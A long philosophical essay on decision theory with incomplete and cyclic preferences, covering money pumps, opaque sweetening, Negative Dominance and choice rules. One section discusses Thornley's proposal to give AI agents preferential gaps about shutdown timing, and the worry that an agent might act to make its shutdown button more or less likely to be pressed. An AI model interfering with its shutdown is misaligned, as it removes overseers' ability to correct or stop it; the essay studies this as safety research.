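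This answers the claim that the agent's preferences have become complete. Whether it also answers Wentworth depends on why we want the agent to have gaps in its preferences. If we care about how the agent will behave after it has chosen a plan, the fact that it would have been willing to choose a different one may not help us.

Petersen finds that the agent may lose some of its freedom to pick when it discovers new options. Suppose its options fall into classes, and it can rank any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. If its preferences are transitive and chance plays no part, it can always pick freely among at least as many options as there are classes. Roughly, these are the best options in each class.

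This guarantee holds only if no improvement to one kind of option could ever make it comparable with the other. Law and music don't meet this condition, because a large enough raise would make her prefer law. Even where the theorem applies, it ensures that some gaps remain, but not necessarily the ones that matter. Petersen accepts that this has to be checked case by case.

### Must advanced artificial agents maximise expected utility?

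Thornley and Petersen developed these ideas partly in response to an argument about artificial intelligence. Its proponents claim that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a course of action that leaves it worse off than another would have, and that a sufficiently advanced agent won't do that. They conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent will maximise expected utility. They often appeal to "coherence theorems", which supposedly establish the first claim.

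Thornley denies that any theorem shows that an agent with incomplete preferences can be led into a sure loss. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about losses. Dutch book theorems are, but they concern an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem shows that a policy avoids being dominated by another if and only if it maximises expected utility relative to some suitable assignment of probabilities. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent with incomplete preferences will do badly.

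Money-pump arguments are supposed to justify completeness independently. Thornley's policy blocks this justification, and it may be more effective for capable machines than in the dispute about rationality. We can show that a capable machine need not lose money through gaps in its preferences by describing a policy it could follow, without deciding whether breaking the policy would be irrational. Training might still produce expected-utility maximisers for some other reason, but no theorem about money pumps can settle whether it will.

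This matters because some researchers want to build agents with gaps deliberately. Thornley has proposed giving an agent preferential gaps between courses of events that differ in when people shut it down, so that it will have no reason to spend resources on making a shutdown more or less likely. An agent with complete preferences would strictly prefer some of these courses of events to others, and so might have reason to interfere with the shutdown button. If capable agents inevitably filled in their gaps, the proposal would fail. Wentworth worries that an agent committed to a plan might work to ensure that the button is pressed, or that it isn't. Petersen answers that Thornley's proposal contains further conditions to prevent this, so Petersen's own theorems don't settle the question.

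*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argued for dropping completeness on different grounds. Developers often collect data about human values by asking people which of two alternatives they prefer, without letting them answer that they can't compare the two. The paper argues that this can make a fully rational person look less than fully rational. This gives designers a reason not to assume completeness merely because their data contain no gaps, but it doesn't show that a machine trained on better data would avoid losses.

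### Transitivity without completeness

Allowing gaps also weakens the rest of the money-pump case for expected utility theory. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity and the version of independence that the theory needs all rely on completeness. Without completeness, his argument for transitivity does not rule out preferring A to B and B to C while having a gap between A and C.

Thornley's policy doesn't suit this person either, because his proof assumes that strict preference is transitive. Suppose she prefers A to B and B to C, and can either take A now or go on to choose between B and C. If she goes on, the policy rules out B because she passed up A, which she prefers to B. That leaves her with C, even though she prefers B to C. Petersen's rule works better because it rules out both B, since she prefers A to B, and C, since she prefers B to C. She therefore takes A at the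 start.

Gustafsson can still argue for strong acyclicity, the condition that Petersen's theorems assume, without using completeness, but he needs either the tie-breaking assumption or the dominance principle that he used to extend the Upfront Money Pump. As Petersen notes, strong acyclicity holds exactly when an agent could fill all the gaps in her preferences and end up with a complete and transitive ranking. This is the core of Jeffrey's requirement that preferences be coherently extendible. So if we reject the rule of caution but accept Gustafsson's other premises, money pumps support the view that an agent may have gaps as long as she could fill them consistently. She may leave A and C unranked, but not rank C above A or be indifferent between them.

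Gaps therefore don't make cycles any safer. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports experimental data in which incompleteness and intransitivity appear together. It notes that economists have shown that a consistent mathematical model can describe preferences with both gaps and cycles of strict preference. But the Upfront Money Pump needs only the cycle, so it works on someone with cyclic preferences whether or not she can rank her other options.

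The situation is different if her preferences are indeterminate rather than incomplete. Suppose she determinately prefers A to B and B to C, and determinately has some ranking of A and C, but it is indeterminate which. If she ranks C above A or is indifferent between them, Gustafsson's money pumps for complete preferences apply. She can avoid them only if she determinately prefers A to C. This helps explain why Gustafsson thinks the argument for transitivity survives indeterminacy but not incompleteness.

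The same distinction affects Chang's pump. Suppose it is indeterminate whether the woman prefers law to music, and she knowingly makes both swaps. If she prefers law, she was wrong to start swaps that would leave her with a worse law job. If she prefers music or is indifferent, she was wrong to exchange music for law minus $20. So she has definitely acted against her preferences, though it is indeterminate when. If she instead has a real gap in her preferences, neither swap by itself goes against any preference she has.

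## How should an agent with incomplete preferences choose under uncertainty?

So far, the woman who can't rank music and law has known which career each choice would give her. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) asks what someone like her should do when she doesn't know. Suppose someone puts a contract with the orchestra in one opaque box and a contract with the law firm in another, tossing a fair coin to decide which goes where. He then adds a dollar to the right-hand box while she watches, and lets her take one box.

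| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | Music and $1 | Law and $1 |
| Left box | Law | Music |

A dollar isn't enough to make her prefer one career to the other, so however the coin landed, she has no preference between the boxes' actual contents. But the right box offers the same chances of music and law as the left one, plus a dollar. Philosophers call this the puzzle of opaque sweetening. Hare says decision theorists can respond in two ways, and he worked out a theory for each.

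### Comparing the chances

Suppose there is only one box, which holds one of the two contracts, and she can take it with or without the dollar. Clearly she should take the dollar. Hare argues that she should also take the dollar when there are two boxes, because the prospects are the same. In both cases, taking the dollar gives her an even chance of music and $1 or law and $1, and leaving it gives her an even chance of music or law. If only prospects matter, she must take the right box, which has the dollar.

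Hare's theory based on this idea, prospectism, permits an option if and only if that option has the highest expected utility on at least one coherent way of filling the gaps in her preferences. However she fills them, each contract is worth more with a dollar than without, so the right box always has the higher expected utility. According to *Decision Theory for Agents with Incomplete Preferences*, by Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield, Hare leans towards this theory.

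Ralf Bader's *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) reaches the same conclusion from a weaker principle. One gamble stochastically dominates another if we can pair off equal chances of their outcomes so that the first gamble's outcome is at least as preferred in every pair and strictly preferred in at least one. Here we can pair music plus $1 with music, and law plus $1 with law, even though the paired outcomes come on different sides of the coin.

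### Comparing the contents state by state

Bales and colleagues think she may take either box. They defend Competitiveness, the principle that an agent may choose an option if, in every state, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. They apply it only where the agent's choice doesn't affect how likely the states are. The left box's outcome is no worse than the right box's whether the coin lands heads or tails.

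Hare himself gave an argument for this side. An agent who could look inside the boxes would have no preference between them whatever she saw, so it seems permissible for her to have no preference now. Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, criticised existing decision theories along similar lines. She objects to requiring a choice that is certain to bring no improvement in value, and calls such a requirement an "expected-value fetish".

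Bales and colleagues also question the comparison with a single box, where she should take the dollar whatever the odds. Suppose a die replaces the coin in the two-box case, and the right box gets the music contract only on a six. Prospectism then lets her take either box. They find this mismatch between the two cases surprising.

The mismatch makes sense, though, because the right box now probably holds law and the left box probably holds music. The more certain this becomes, the closer she is to choosing between law with a dollar and music, which she can't rank. Even a small change in the odds can remove the requirement to take the dollar, which may be surprising. On the two utility functions used earlier, music scores 10 and 4, and law scores 6 and 7. Suppose a dollar adds 0.01 to each score. If the chance that the right box holds law is 50.2% instead of 50%, the left box has the higher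 expected score on the first function. So prospectism rarely requires her to take the dollar outside examples with perfectly fair coins.

### Why she should take the dollar

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reply to the argument about looking inside the boxes. Suppose one ticket pays $2 if a fair coin lands heads and $1 if it lands tails, and another pays the reverse. An agent knows she won't be indifferent between the tickets once she sees the coin, but she should be indifferent now. So she can't always adopt an attitude just because she would have it with full information. Anyone who thinks she may do so when the attitude is a lack of preference has to explain why.

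They can also answer Schoenfield. The woman cares about fulfilment and money. If the coin lands one way, the right box gives her the more fulfilling career, and if it lands the other way, the left box does, so fulfilment favours neither box. The difference in salary cancels out in the same way, but the right box also contains a dollar, so money favours the right box. She can therefore prefer the right box without caring about expected value for its own sake.

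Hare's simpler argument is that the dollar is a reason to take the right box and the agent knows of no reason to take the left. Bales and colleagues reply with a case about a man who has lost his clothes in a fire. A charity puts a voucher for a suit shop in one box and a voucher for a casual clothes shop in the other, with a coin toss determining which goes where, and adds a dollar to the right box. If the coin lands heads, the casual voucher goes in the left box and the charity also puts a suit in each box. If it lands tails, the casual voucher goes in the right box and there are no suits.

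The man badly wants a suit together with casual clothes, and only the left box gives him a chance of that. But counting the items separately favors the right box, because each box offers an even chance of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right box has a dollar. This is a good objection to counting items, but it doesn't affect the comparison of prospects, because the boxes offer different chances of getting both a suit and casual clothes.

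Francis and Gustafsson's main argument starts from gambles that involve no gaps. Suppose there is a third job that she hates, and that both music and law are better than it in every respect. She should then be indifferent between getting music on heads and the hated job on tails, and getting them the other way round. The same goes for law and the hated job. Now consider these gambles, whose three states are equally likely:

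| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Music | Law | Hated job |
| 2 | Hated job | Law | Music |
| 3 | Law | Hated job | Music |
| 4 | Law | Music | Hated job |

Each gamble is the previous one with the hated job and one of the careers swapped. If she may ignore a state in which two gambles give her the same thing (the sure-thing principle), she should be indifferent to each swap. By transitivity, she should then be indifferent between gambles 1 and 4, which differ only in whether she gets music in state 1 and law in state 2 or the reverse.

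It follows that swapping the contracts in the left box, so that it holds music on heads and law on tails, would make it neither better nor worse. But the right box is better than this swapped version by a dollar whether the coin lands heads or tails. By transitivity, she should prefer the right box to the left. To reject this conclusion, she would have to give up transitivity or the sure-thing principle, or care which side of the coin gives her the hated job.

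Competitiveness has another drawback, which Lederman illustrates in *Of marbles and matchsticks* with a woman called Mira. She collects marbles and matchsticks and always wants more of each. The tenth marble is worth as much to her as the fourth, the same goes for matchsticks, and she neither likes nor dislikes risk. She can't decide whether to give up two marbles for four matchsticks, and she still can't decide when offered five.

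Mira must choose between two gambles on the same coin toss. In the first, she loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four on tails, so the gamble is worth nothing to her. In the second, she loses two marbles on heads and wins four on tails, so the gamble is worth one free marble to her. She should prefer the second gamble. But she has no preference between losing four matchsticks and losing two marbles, or between winning four matchsticks and winning four marbles, so Competitiveness permits either gamble.

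Hare's theory for this side, deferentialism, is even more permissive. It lets Mira fill the gaps in her preferences differently for each state. Suppose she would win 100 matchsticks if a coin landed heads and lose one if it landed tails. She could give matchsticks a weight of 1/1000 on heads and 999/1000 on tails. The win then counts for 0.1 and the loss for 0.999, so she may refuse the toss even though no marbles are at stake.

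### Negative Dominance

These arguments favour comparing prospects, but doing so still leaves a puzzle, which Lederman found in a gamble he calls the Hard Game. If a fair coin lands heads, Mira gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles. If it lands tails, she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. She has no preference between making either trade and keeping what she has. The puzzle is whether she should prefer the gamble to keeping what she has.

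Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance implies that she shouldn't. It requires anyone who prefers one gamble to another to prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. The principle doesn't apply to people who enjoy gambling or who want a coin toss to decide for them. It is uncontroversial for people with complete preferences, because it then rules out only preferring a gamble whose best outcome is no better than the other gamble's worst.

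To see its appeal, imagine that Mira can keep what she has or make either of two trades, and has no preference among the three options. Someone then replaces the two trades with a single option, a coin toss that decides which trade she makes. It would be strange if this made her choice easy.

Negative Dominance allows the woman with the boxes to take the dollar, because she prefers music plus $1 to music alone, and the principle doesn't require these outcomes to occur in the same state. One can therefore accept Negative Dominance and still reject Competitiveness.

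On average, though, Mira wins one matchstick and one marble in the Hard Game, and she would gladly take that for certain. Lederman doesn't find this appeal to averages convincing on its own. A game in which she wins four of each on heads and loses two of each on tails has the same average, but in the Hard Game she never gains one good without losing some of the other.

### The clash with Independence

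The same conclusion follows from weaker assumptions. One is that when only marbles or only matchsticks vary, Mira treats a gamble as exactly as good as its average. This is more or less what it means to value each good in proportion to its quantity and to be neutral about risk. The other is the Independence axiom, in a form that lets us replace part of a gamble with something exactly as good without making the gamble better or worse. The argument goes down this table, where each pair of numbers gives the change in her matchsticks and then in her marbles:

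| Option | Equally likely changes | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Keep what she has | (0, 0) | |
| Die Roll | (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4), (0, −4) | Exactly as good |
| Improved Die Roll | (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4), (4, −4) | Better |
| Hard Game | (4, −2), (−2, 4) | Exactly as good |

1. An even chance of winning or losing four matchsticks is worth nothing to her, and so is an even chance of winning or losing four marbles. The Die Roll combines these two gambles, so by Independence it is exactly as good as keeping what she has.
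2. The Improved Die Roll adds four marbles to one of the losses and four matchsticks to the other, so it is better.
3. In the Improved Die Roll, (−4, 4) and (0, 4) differ only in matchsticks and average (−2, 4), while (4, 0) and (4, −4) differ only in marbles and average (4, −2). By Independence, we can replace each pair with its average, which gives the Hard Game.

So Mira must prefer the Hard Game to what she has, and Negative Dominance is false if Independence is true. In a more formal paper, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) proves that the clash doesn't depend on Mira's exact attitudes. It also arises for someone who values each extra marble less than the last, or who can settle many trades between the two goods. It does require that the person have a gap between what they have and each of two trades, but no gap between what they have and some average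 of the two. This pattern is hard to avoid for someone who treats the goods symmetrically.

Anyone who represents Mira by a set of utility functions has to give up Negative Dominance. Suppose one function counts a matchstick as 3 and a marble as 1, and the other does the reverse. The trades then score 10 and −2 on the first function, and −2 and 10 on the second. What she has scores 0 on both, so there is a gap between it and each trade. But the Hard Game scores 4 on both functions, so she prefers it to what she has.

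Lederman also proposes a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and drops Independence. Its main principle, Good Expectations, applies only to gambles whose outcomes Mira can rank, and requires her to treat such a gamble as exactly as good as its average. She should therefore accept an even chance of winning four of each or losing two of each. The principle doesn't apply to the Hard Game, because she can't rank its outcomes. Lederman adds stochastic dominance, so the theory also requires taking the dollar in Hare's case, and he proves that the theory is consistent.

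Anyone who accepts this theory has to reject a step in the argument above, most plausibly the last one, and Lederman admits that he can't explain why that step should fail. Many philosophers reject Independence because they think a person may be averse to risk. But they usually hold only that such a person *may* violate it, whereas on this theory Mira has to violate it even though she is neutral about risk. Gustafsson's money pump for Independence doesn't settle the matter, since it assumes completeness.

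### Which principle should go?

Lederman objects that if we keep Independence, Mira must prefer the Hard Game because of some feature of the game as a whole, and he asks why. Francis and Gustafsson answer with an example about a job. One contract pays $160,000 with 35 days of vacation. The alternative is a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. Someone might be unable to rank the first contract against either possible result of the toss and still prefer it to the toss, which averages only $150,000 and 30 days. Her preference violates Negative Dominance, but pay and vacation, the two things she cares about, both support it.

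The same explanation works for Mira. An even chance of gaining four matchsticks outweighs an even chance of losing two, and the same is true of marbles, so nothing she cares about counts against the game overall. Lederman can repeat that Mira will never receive the average, but if she is neutral about risk, she already lets a gain in one state make up for a loss in another, and it is hard to see why she should stop when the other good varies too. Negative Dominance therefore seems the better principle to give up.

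Mira's three-way choice remains awkward. Isaac Levi held that an option is permissible only if it is best on at least one of the agent's value functions. On each of Mira's two functions, one of the trades beats keeping what she has, so Levi's rule forbids her to keep it when both trades are available, although she may keep it when only one is. This would make her preference for the coin toss less strange, but Lederman finds the combination implausible. Levi's rule also violates the expansion condition, as does Gerasimou's rule for choosing when there is a decoy.

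### Do the puzzles count against incompleteness?

Ryan Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* argues that no decision theory for people with incomplete preferences can jointly satisfy a few constraints that are each plausible. Someone with complete preferences can satisfy both Negative Dominance and Independence, so one might conclude that incompleteness causes the conflict between them. Lederman thinks his puzzle should make us only somewhat more confident that rationality requires completeness.

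He argues that the requirement would be odd if betterness itself had gaps. Suppose Mira knows that four marbles for two matchsticks would be neither better nor worse for her than what she has, nor equally good, and that nothing else is at stake. If we told her to form a preference or become indifferent, she could fairly ask why. So the puzzle supports completeness only to the extent that it shows betterness is complete.

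Lederman doubts that it shows this, because betterness among gambles may be a different relation from betterness among outcomes. People disagree about how to compare the value of casino bets, but this gives us no reason to doubt that we can compare bundles of dollar bills. Similarly, gambles over marbles and matchsticks could be hard to evaluate even if the outcomes form a complete ranking.

The puzzle is also easier for those who think that apparent gaps in betterness are really vagueness. They can say it is definitely true that one of the two trades is better for Mira than what she has, but indeterminate which one. The Hard Game could then be definitely better for her even though neither trade is, and she could have good reason to prefer the game without preferring either trade. But people like Raz, who think that some options really are incomparable, can't use this explanation. They need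 something like Francis and Gustafsson's, which appeals only to the separate things a person cares about.

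## What should an agent choose before its preferences are repaired?

The candidate with the three contracts may eventually change one of her preferences, but suppose the dean wants a signature by Friday. The standard advice is to choose a best option, or at least one such that she prefers no other available option to it. She has no such option, since she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Nondeterminacy, cycles and rational choice* (Herlitz 2020) points out that standard criteria of rational choice then forbid every option and so give her no guidance.

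If an agent's preferences have gaps but no cycles, every finite menu contains an option to which she prefers no other. She can find one by starting anywhere and repeatedly moving to an option she prefers. Without a cycle, she never returns to an earlier option, so she must eventually stop. However, she may have several possible stopping points and no preference among them.

### Choosing from a cycle

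Suppose the dean adds a fourth contract, A minus $20. The candidate prefers both A and C to it, but she prefers it to B. Several rules offer a substitute for choosing a best option, and they treat the fourth contract differently:

| Rule | A | B | C | A minus $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing available is preferred to it | No | No | No | No |
| Top cycle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uncovered choice | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
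| Maximal lottery (with the strengths given below) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 |

The top-cycle rule, which goes back to work by Schwartz in 1972, permits an option if a chain of weak preferences leads from it to every other option on the menu. A minus $20 qualifies because the candidate prefers it to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Choice functions and hard choices*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2021) give an example in which three options form a cycle and are all preferred to a fourth. The rule permits the three and excludes the fourth, and they think no hard choice remains. *Optimization and Beyond* (2024) likewise recommends treating all options in the top cycle as equally good and picking one arbitrarily.

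The candidate would then treat A and A minus $20 as equally good, even though they are the same job and A pays $20 more. Her preference for the higher salary is fine, whatever is wrong with her other preferences.

There is a consistency argument for the rule. Ehlers and Sprumont (2008), in *Weakened WARP and top-cycle choice rules*, propose that someone who selects X and rejects Y in one situation should never select Y and reject X in another. Suppose the candidate follows her preferences when choosing between two contracts. Offered only B and A minus $20, she selects A minus $20 and rejects B, so she can't select B and reject A minus $20 when offered all four. In general, if she is willing to sign one contract, she must also be willing to sign any contract she prefers to it. Because her preferences form a cycle, she must be willing to sign all four. The condition suits someone with a ranking,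 but here it makes her willing to take a pay cut for nothing, so she should probably drop it.

The uncovered-choice rule, which Gustafsson discusses in *Money-Pump Arguments*, permits only uncovered options and so excludes the pay cut. Option X covers option Y if she prefers X to Y and to everything she prefers Y to. A covers A minus $20 because she prefers A to it and to B, the only contract she likes less than A minus $20. Nothing covers A, B or C. For example, she prefers C to A, but C doesn't cover A because she prefers A to B and doesn't prefer C to B. Covering can't be cyclic even when preference is, so the rule always permits at least one option on a finite menu.

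*Cognitive equilibrium*, which studies a single decision maker with cyclic preferences, describes a property that helps explain the rule's appeal. If the candidate is about to sign A and is tempted by C, she can remind herself that she prefers B to C and A to B. She can't defend A minus $20 against A in this way, because the only contract she prefers to A is C, and she also prefers C to A minus $20. But she can defend A, B and C equally well, so the property doesn't help her choose among them. Sorting the contracts into categories, as Andreou suggested for the self-torturer, wouldn't help either if all three are acceptable jobs.

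### Drawing lots

The candidate could instead choose by a lottery, with different chances for different contracts. A lottery is maximal if the chooser doesn't prefer any option or any other lottery to it. Germain Kreweras published the idea in 1965 and Fishburn arrived at it independently in 1984, both for elections. In an election, the size of the majority for X over Y measures how strongly the voters prefer X to Y. For one person, Fishburn's skew-symmetric utility can measure strength of preference instead.

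Suppose the candidate prefers A to B with a strength of 1, B to C with a strength of 2, and C to A with a strength of 3. Her maximal lottery gives her A with a chance of 1/3, B with 1/2 and C with 1/6. To check this, we compare the lottery with each contract, multiplying strengths by chances:

| Lottery compared with | From A | From B | From C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 × 1/2 | +3 × 1/6 | 0 |
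| B | +1 × 1/3 | 0 | −2 × 1/6 | 0 |
| C | −3 × 1/3 | +2 × 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

She is indifferent between this lottery and each of the three contracts, and therefore between it and any other lottery over them. Suppose the $20 deduction makes every comparison worse for A by 0.1, so that she prefers A to A minus $20 by 0.1, A minus $20 to B by 0.9, and C to A minus $20 by 3.1. She then prefers the lottery to A minus $20 by 0.1, so adding that contract to the menu does not change her choice.

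A lottery of this kind always exists. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) explain in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* that it is an optimal strategy in a two-player game. Each player names an option, and the strength of preference between the two options determines who wins and by how much. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that the game has an optimal strategy, and there is almost always only one.

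The main drawback is that we have to assume the strengths. We know only which contract the candidate prefers in each pair, and by choosing suitable strengths we could justify any lottery that gives each contract some chance. Strengthening her preference for a contract can also make her less likely to get it. If her preference for C over A doubled in strength from 3 to 6, her chance of getting C would fall from 1/6 to 1/9, and her chance of getting B would rise to 2/3. With the old chances, she would now prefer C to the lottery because she prefers C to A so strongly. To prevent this, the new lottery has to give A a smaller chance and B, which she prefers to C, a larger one.

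She could count every strength as 1 and give each contract a chance of 1/3. But for elections, Brandl, Brandt and Stricker prove that, among methods that use maximal lotteries, only those that take the size of majorities into account are Pareto efficient, meaning that no alternative would be better for some voters and worse for none.

Even if her preferences have the right strengths, the lottery satisfies her only until she draws. If she draws B, she has no reason to draw again, since she is indifferent between B and the lottery. But she prefers A to B, and A is still on the desk.

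### Choosing among unranked options

The woman who can't rank music and law has more than one acceptable option. Sen recommends choosing any option as long as the agent prefers no available alternative to it. Levi's rule, which came up in Mira's case, is stricter because it requires the option to be best on at least one admissible utility function. Weighted averages of admissible functions are also admissible.

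The rules disagree if the woman can also become a music teacher, and teaching is a poor compromise:

| Career | First function | Second function | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Law | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Teaching | 6.5 | 5 | 5.75 |

She doesn't prefer music to teaching, because the second function ranks teaching higher, and she doesn't prefer law to teaching, because the first function does. Sen's rule therefore permits teaching, but Levi's rule forbids it because teaching doesn't come first on any weighted average of the two functions. Music beats teaching when the second function's weight is below 7/9, and law beats teaching when that weight is above 1/5.

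Levi's rule seems right here if she can toss a coin. An even chance of music or law has expected scores of 8 and 5.5, which are higher than teaching's scores on both functions. So she prefers tossing a coin between music and law to teaching, although she prefers neither career to teaching. Someone who accepts Lederman's Negative Dominance would reject this argument, because under that principle she may not prefer a gamble to an alternative unless she prefers at least one of the gamble's outcomes to that alternative. But the earlier reasons for doubting the principle also support Levi's rule.

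Levi's rule allows some compromises. If teaching scored 8 and 6.5, the equal average would rank it first at 7.25, and the coin toss would no longer beat it. *Optimization and Beyond* agrees with Levi that Sen's rule gives poor advice, but it doesn't assess Levi's.

### Picking, waiting and staying put

Levi's rule still leaves her with both music and law. For a single choice, she can toss a coin or just take one. She could also use a tie-breaker, such as accepting whichever offer arrived first, but Herlitz (2019) shows in *Nondeterminacy, Two-Step Models, and Justified Choice* that a second criterion can make choices inconsistent. Suppose the law offer arrived first, then music, then the slightly better-paid law-plus. If she has all three offers, she drops law because she prefers law-plus, and then takes music because it arrived before law-plus. If she has only law and music, she takes law.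 Removing law-plus, which she wouldn't have chosen anyway, therefore changes her choice from music to law.

Herlitz suggests restricting which tie-breakers people may use, using conditions like those in theories of vagueness that consider every way of making a vague ranking precise. Always breaking ties with the same admissible utility function would avoid the inconsistency. That function ranks law-plus above law, as she does, so combining it with her preferences can't produce a circle.

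The agent might also refuse to choose yet. Van Hees and colleagues follow Gerasimou in allowing a choice rule to select nothing from a menu, which Gerasimou interprets as refusing or deferring. They call this a hard choice. Something may later settle the matter, but the agent either doesn't make the selection herself or doesn't make it as a full exercise of her agency. They hold that gaps in preferences can create hard choices, but cycles alone don't.

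The opposite seems at least as plausible. If the woman takes the law job, there is no available career that she prefers to it, whereas the candidate will prefer another contract whichever one she signs. In either case, waiting has its own consequences and should be counted as one of the options. If the woman waits and both offers lapse, she gets neither job, although she would prefer either one to unemployment. Waiting makes sense if she expects to learn something or think the matter through, and if the delay doesn't do too much harm.

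Sometimes an agent lacks a preference because she isn't confident enough in her beliefs. *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill 2016) describes an urn of black and white balls from which someone has seen 15 draws, nine of them black. She may be happy to bet on black when she stands to win $15 or lose $10, but have no preference about the same bet when she stands to win $1.5 million or lose $1 million, because she isn't confident enough for such high stakes. Hill distinguishes two ways of choosing if she has to choose anyway. She can rely only on beliefs that are firm enough for the stakes, like a government that bases its climate policy only on full scientific certainties, or she can go on hunches, like an entrepreneur who follows a gut feeling.

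Finally, she could stay with what she has unless she prefers something else. Hill notes that economists such as Bewley, Masatlioglu and Ok have used incomplete preferences to model this attachment to the status quo. For a single choice between law and music, the rule is as arbitrary as flipping a coin, since she will be a lawyer only because she already had the law offer. Its advantage appears when she faces several choices in a row.

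### Which rules still allow a loss?

None of the rules for cycles protects the candidate. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson considers someone who uses the uncovered-choice rule to pick a plan in the dean's original series of offers. The rule permits B, so she can plan to trade A for C and C for B and then stop. But when the dean offers A minus $20 for B, only those two contracts are left, and the rule requires her to take the deal. The top-cycle rule and the maximal lottery do no better, because they also select the preferred option whenever there are only two. Keeping the status quo doesn't help either, since she prefers each contract the dean offers to the one she holds. If she looks ahead in the Upfront Money Pump, each of her decisions is again between two results, so all these rules lead her to pay at once.

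Herlitz (2020), in *Non-transitive better than relations and rational choice*, argues that if we have compelling reasons for a view on which "better than" is not transitive, we should revise our method of choosing rather than the view. To avoid the dean's scheme, though, the new method would sometimes have to require the candidate to take the less preferred of two options, not just improve choices among three or four.

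The choice of rule matters more when preferences have gaps. In Chang's pump, the woman can swap a law job for a music job, and then the music job for the law job minus $20. When she can't rank two options, Sen's rule and Levi's both permit either one, so both allow her to make both swaps. If she tosses a coin each time, she has a one in four chance of ending up with the worse law job. She can avoid this by tossing a coin once to choose a utility function and using it throughout, or by following Thornley's policy on refused options.

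A badly chosen tie-breaker can make her pay to keep what she already has. Suppose she breaks ties by taking whichever option arrived earlier, and law arrived first, then music, then law-plus. She holds law-plus, and someone offers to swap it for law-plus minus $20, then for law, then for music, ending the series when she accepts. If she reached the last offer, she would take music over law-plus. At the second offer she would therefore be choosing between law and music, and would take law. So at the first offer she is choosing between law-plus minus $20 and law, and she pays the $20 if the raise was larger than that.

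Keeping the status quo prevents such losses if her strict preferences are transitive. She swaps only when she prefers the new job, so any series of swaps leaves her with a job she prefers to the one she started with. But like Wentworth and Lorell's committee, she misses gains such as reaching law-plus by way of music.

This protection depends on transitivity, which the person with the urn may violate. Hill thinks this person could reasonably prefer, at every step up to the largest bet, to add $15 to her possible gain and $10 to her possible loss. She could then accept 100,000 increases, preferring each new bet to the one she held, and end up risking $1 million on a bet she doesn't prefer to not betting.

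## Does rationality say which preference to give up?

None of the rules for choosing from a cycle protects the candidate from the dean, so she has some reason to change her preferences. If she reverses her preference for C over A, her ranking is A, B, C and she signs the full professorship. Reversing A over B instead puts B first, and reversing B over C puts C first. So the contract she signs depends on which preference she gives up, but the argument against cycles shows only that she shouldn't keep all three.

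### Wide-scope and narrow-scope requirements

A wide-scope requirement forbids a combination of attitudes but leaves open which of them to drop. John Broome and many others read the ban on cycles as wide-scope. On their reading, rationality requires that a person not prefer A to B, B to C and C to A all at once. A narrow-scope requirement applies to a person who already has certain attitudes and requires her to have another. For example, if she prefers A to B and B to C, rationality requires her to prefer A to C.

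The narrow-scope reading oddly implies that any two of her preferences require her to reverse the third. If she met all three requirements, she would prefer A to C, C to B and B to A, which is the same cycle in reverse. If she formed a preference on a whim, the narrow-scope reading would also require her to fit her other preferences to it, whereas the wide-scope reading would let her give it up.

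The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* treats the dispute about scope as part of the study of structural rationality, or whether a person's attitudes fit together. Broome argues that scope doesn't affect who counts as fully rational, since anyone who fully satisfies the wide-scope version of a requirement also satisfies the narrow-scope one. Scope can therefore matter only when someone is not fully rational.

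Niko Kolodny objects that requirements on how to revise one's attitudes specify which attitude to change. Suppose someone believes that the evidence for a conclusion is decisive but doesn't believe the conclusion. She could remove the conflict by deciding that the evidence is weak, but her failure to believe the conclusion is no reason to think so. She ought to reason from the evidence to the conclusion. Kolodny thinks that arguing about scope has little point if the requirements concern only which attitudes a person has at one time, and not how she changes them.

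He seems right about the evidence, but none of the candidate's preferences is a judgement about the support for another, and she can reason from any two to a revision of the third. If she also judges that the extra pay doesn't justify preferring C to A, she should drop that preference, but then her judgement about pay, not the ban on cycles, determines which preference to give up.

Reasoning from her existing preferences may not be enough to remove the cycle in the candidate's preferences. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2018), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, ask whether reasoning, as Broome understands it, can give people transitive preferences. They distinguish consistency requirements from closedness requirements, which require a person to have the attitudes that follow from those she already has. The candidate can reason from A over B and B over C to A over C. But she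 already prefers C to A, so she still has to decide whether to accept the conclusion or give up one of the preferences that led to it.

### Is there a reason to be coherent as such?

Kolodny also doubts that anyone has a reason to be coherent for its own sake. According to Daoust (2020), Broome is convinced that people ought to meet requirements such as having consistent beliefs but cannot find a satisfactory argument for this, whereas Kolodny argues that there is no reason to be consistent. Someone who believes both a claim and its negation holds at least one of them without sufficient evidence. If she followed the evidence, the contradiction would disappear without any separate demand for consistency. Likewise, if the candidate had sufficient reason to prefer A to B and B to C, perhaps she could not also have sufficient reason to prefer C to A.

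This explanation doesn't cover every cycle. Suppose the woman choosing between music and law can reasonably prefer either career, even if law comes with a small raise ("law-plus"). She can then reasonably prefer music to law-plus and law to music, and she ought to prefer law-plus to law. Each preference is reasonable by itself, but together they form a cycle. The Upfront Money Pump works on her if she has all three, and she can't find the fault by checking her reasons for one pair at a time.

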